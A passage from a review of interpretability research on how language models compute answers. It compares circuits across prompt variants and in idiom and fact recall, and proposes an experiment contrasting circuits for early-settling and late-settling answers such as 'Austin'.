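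The original circuit has 110 edges. The restored edges bring the total to 120 with one extra sentence and 130 with two, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. All three circuits use the same 26 nodes. These percentages are high partly because the search started from the original circuit and added to it. But Nainani and colleagues also searched the whole model for other heads that copy or suppress names and found none with a substantial effect, which is better evidence of reuse.

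The added edges all feed heads in the first five of the model's 12 layers, and they make the right answer less likely. The harder prompts here give the same mechanism conflicting information rather than requiring a longer computation. This fits the fixed-depth account better than the truncation account.

### The same heads with different signals

A circuit made of whole heads can miss a difference in what those heads respond to. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method analyses why a head attends from one position to another. If $x_d$ is the state at the position doing the reading and $x_s$ is the state at the position it reads from, the attention score before the softmax is

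$$x_d^{\top}\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s),$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ belongs to the head, and $u_k$, $v_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from its singular value decomposition. Each term is a possible channel of communication. It raises the score when one state contains the direction $u_k$ and the other contains the matching direction $v_k$. The method removes what earlier components wrote along these directions, starting with the most important contributions, until the head stops attending to that position. It then traces the earlier heads in the same way.

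Franco and colleagues traced the drink task on prompts that the models answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by their overlap in edges and directions. In the smallest GPT-2, the circuits formed two clusters, one for prompts that mention the right name first ("Mary and John") and one for prompts that mention it second ("John and Mary"). In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters, which depended on wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

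In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output in both clusters, but different signals direct it to that name. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated method labels "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the layer 9 head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them and judged how well they fit. The difference in the signals doesn't depend on the labels. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, which is a more serious gap for the Austin prompts because MLPs seem to play a large part in recalling facts.

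### Instructions and examples

"Tokyo" completes both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", but the first prompt describes the task and the second only gives examples. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads involved in these two styles of prompt on 17 tasks. They applied the logit lens to the output of each head in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for heads whose top ten tokens included a word for the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms.

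On average, the two styles shared 73% of these heads. The heads also seemed to do the same job in both. When Yang and colleagues copied the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", outputs from either style improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not.

The heads had stronger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong, and artificially strengthening those outputs corrected some of the wrong answers. A badly worded prompt may therefore fail because it activates the usual mechanism too weakly. When the model still answers correctly, weaker activation could delay the answer without changing the circuit, as in the race between "Austin" and "Houston", but Yang and colleagues didn't measure the layer at which each answer settled.

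The 73% applies only to heads that produce recognisable words for the task. Selecting heads this way may favour those that represent the task in the same way regardless of the prompt's format. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on function vectors, another internal representation of a task, found mostly different heads for instructions and examples. Two prompts can share one part of a circuit and differ in another.

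### Memorised phrases

One way to look for a short route is to study how a model completes memorised phrases. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms, such as "play it by ear", whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model completed it correctly, and compared these idioms with the ones it got wrong and with short passages from Wikipedia.

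With the logit lens, the completion of a memorised idiom typically appeared in two stages. In the largest GPT-2 model tested, the completion's rank improved until about layer 20 of 36, while its probability stayed below 10%. The probability then rose sharply, to an average of more than 60%. The stages were less distinct for the other texts.

At the first layer of the 24-layer GPT-2, memorised words started further from the top of the ranking than the other predictions, with an average rank of about 6,000 compared with about 3,000. Haviv and colleagues suggest that local patterns, such as common word pairs, raise many ordinary predictions early, whereas the model has to process the whole phrase to complete an idiom.

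Researchers tested what the layers contribute on 100 memorised idioms by switching off most of the feed-forward output in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the early layers often changed the model's answer, but the effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, it rarely changed the answer and mainly reduced the model's confidence.

The late layers contribute to these predictions, even if they don't choose the word. This counts against the strictest form of the truncation account. But the experiment doesn't show that memorised answers use a different mechanism, because it disabled layers only for memorised idioms. Disabling early layers also changes the input to later ones, so ordinary predictions might be just as sensitive to it. The comparison texts also had different answers.

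### Recalling a fact or guessing it

A model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because the name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these possibilities in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They divided factual completions into three groups:

- Recalled facts are correct answers about well-known subjects that the model gives consistently across different wordings, with no obvious clue in the prompt.
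- Heuristic answers are consistent answers about invented people, which the model can't have memorised. The clue may be the name or the wording of the prompt.
- Guesses are answers of the right type, such as a city, that the model doesn't give consistently when the wording changes.

They then corrupted the subject's name and restored one internal state at a time to see which states brought back the original prediction. For recalled facts in GPT-2 XL, MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most. For guesses, late layers at the last position in the prompt were decisive. For heuristic answers, no position stood out in this test, but under the logit lens, MLPs at the last position appeared to produce the answer.

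A second test prevented the last position from attending to the subject. The predicted token's probability fell by up to 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses, but hardly at all for heuristic answers. Besides answers based on the subject's name, the heuristic group included answers suggested by the wording alone, such as "London" after "was born in". These don't depend on the subject, which may explain the small drop.

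This is some of the best evidence that a model can produce the same kind of answer in different ways. However, the comparison doesn't hold the answer fixed, and predictions based on recalled facts tend to have higher probabilities than those in the other groups. Saynova and colleagues found that their results changed when they analyzed high- and low-probability predictions separately, so part of the difference could reflect the model's confidence. A stronger test would compare predictions about people from Sweden whose birthplace the model knows with equally probable predictions about invented people who have Swedish names.

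The study also shows that averages can mislead. Saynova and colleagues pooled the three groups in roughly equal numbers, so about two-thirds of the examples weren't recalled facts. The pooled result still looked like pure fact recall, with middle-layer MLPs at the subject as the main cause.

### Two routes to "Austin" in one run

A single prediction can also involve several routes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It uses attribution graphs, a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a substitute trained to approximate them, whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. The graph for a prompt shows which features contribute to which others and to the output.

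In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, these raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to features that favour saying "Austin", bypassing the Texas features. The model therefore uses both the two-step path and the shortcut in the same forward pass.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the output changed to "Sacramento". The two-step route must therefore affect the output strongly enough to override the shortcut on this prompt.

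Addition shows a different kind of parallel processing. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the answer while another computes its last digit, and the model combines the two results. Each route supplies part of the answer, so neither is an easier version of the other.

Parallel routes make it harder to choose between the three accounts. The shortcut might make "Austin" readable before the two-step route has finished, which could also explain why final answers sometimes appear before the intermediate fact. For a less familiar city, the model might use the same two routes but with a weaker shortcut, so the answer would settle later. The timing would then depend on how much each route contributes.

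The original graphs show what information attention moved but not why a head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns as well. Researchers from five organisations have also replicated and extended the graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

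### An experiment to compare early and late answers

None of the studies covered here groups inputs with the same answer by settling layer and compares the circuits for the early and late groups. Lioubashevski and colleagues came close by pairing positions with the same prediction and different settling layers, but they copied whole states between them instead of comparing circuits.

An experiment could separate difficulty from settling layer by dividing both one-fact and two-fact prompts into those that settle early and those that settle late. All four groups should have the same mix of answers and similar final leads.

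The counterfactual prompts need matching too. The Texas prompt could go with "The capital of Georgia is", and the Dallas prompt with "The capital of the state containing Savannah is". The answer to both is "Atlanta", so both circuits would have to account for the same lead of "Austin" over "Atlanta".

The researchers would then find a circuit for each group, using the smallest one that reaches a set level of faithfulness so that an easy circuit can be smaller than a hard one. For prompts of equal difficulty, the accounts predict different patterns of transfer:

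| Account | Late-settling circuit on early-settling prompts | Early-settling circuit on late-settling prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Works | Fails because it lacks edges in later layers |
| Fixed depth | Works | Works |
| Different mechanisms | Fails | Fails |

Two baselines would show how much failure to expect by chance. The first tests circuits found from different random samples of the same group on each other. The second shuffles the "early" and "late" labels among prompts with the same answer and repeats the whole analysis. The second baseline matters because any division of the prompts can produce circuits that look different. Rai and colleagues used an algorithm to group prompts by the edges that mattered most for each prompt. The algorithm separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently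 more distinct than circuits from random groups.

One-way transfer would need a further check, since an incomplete early circuit could also cause it. The researchers could disable the later-layer edges found only in the late circuit, leaving the rest of the full model intact. Under the truncation account, this should barely change the lead of "Austin" on early-settling prompts but greatly reduce it on late-settling ones. If the lead shrinks on both, the early circuit was incomplete.

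Even if the circuits transfer in both directions, the same heads may receive different signals, as they do when GPT-2 finds the right name in two different ways. Franco and colleagues' method could check this for the attention heads. They have already used it to trace a version of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. Attribution graphs could cover the MLPs and show whether a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is stronger on the prompts that settle early.
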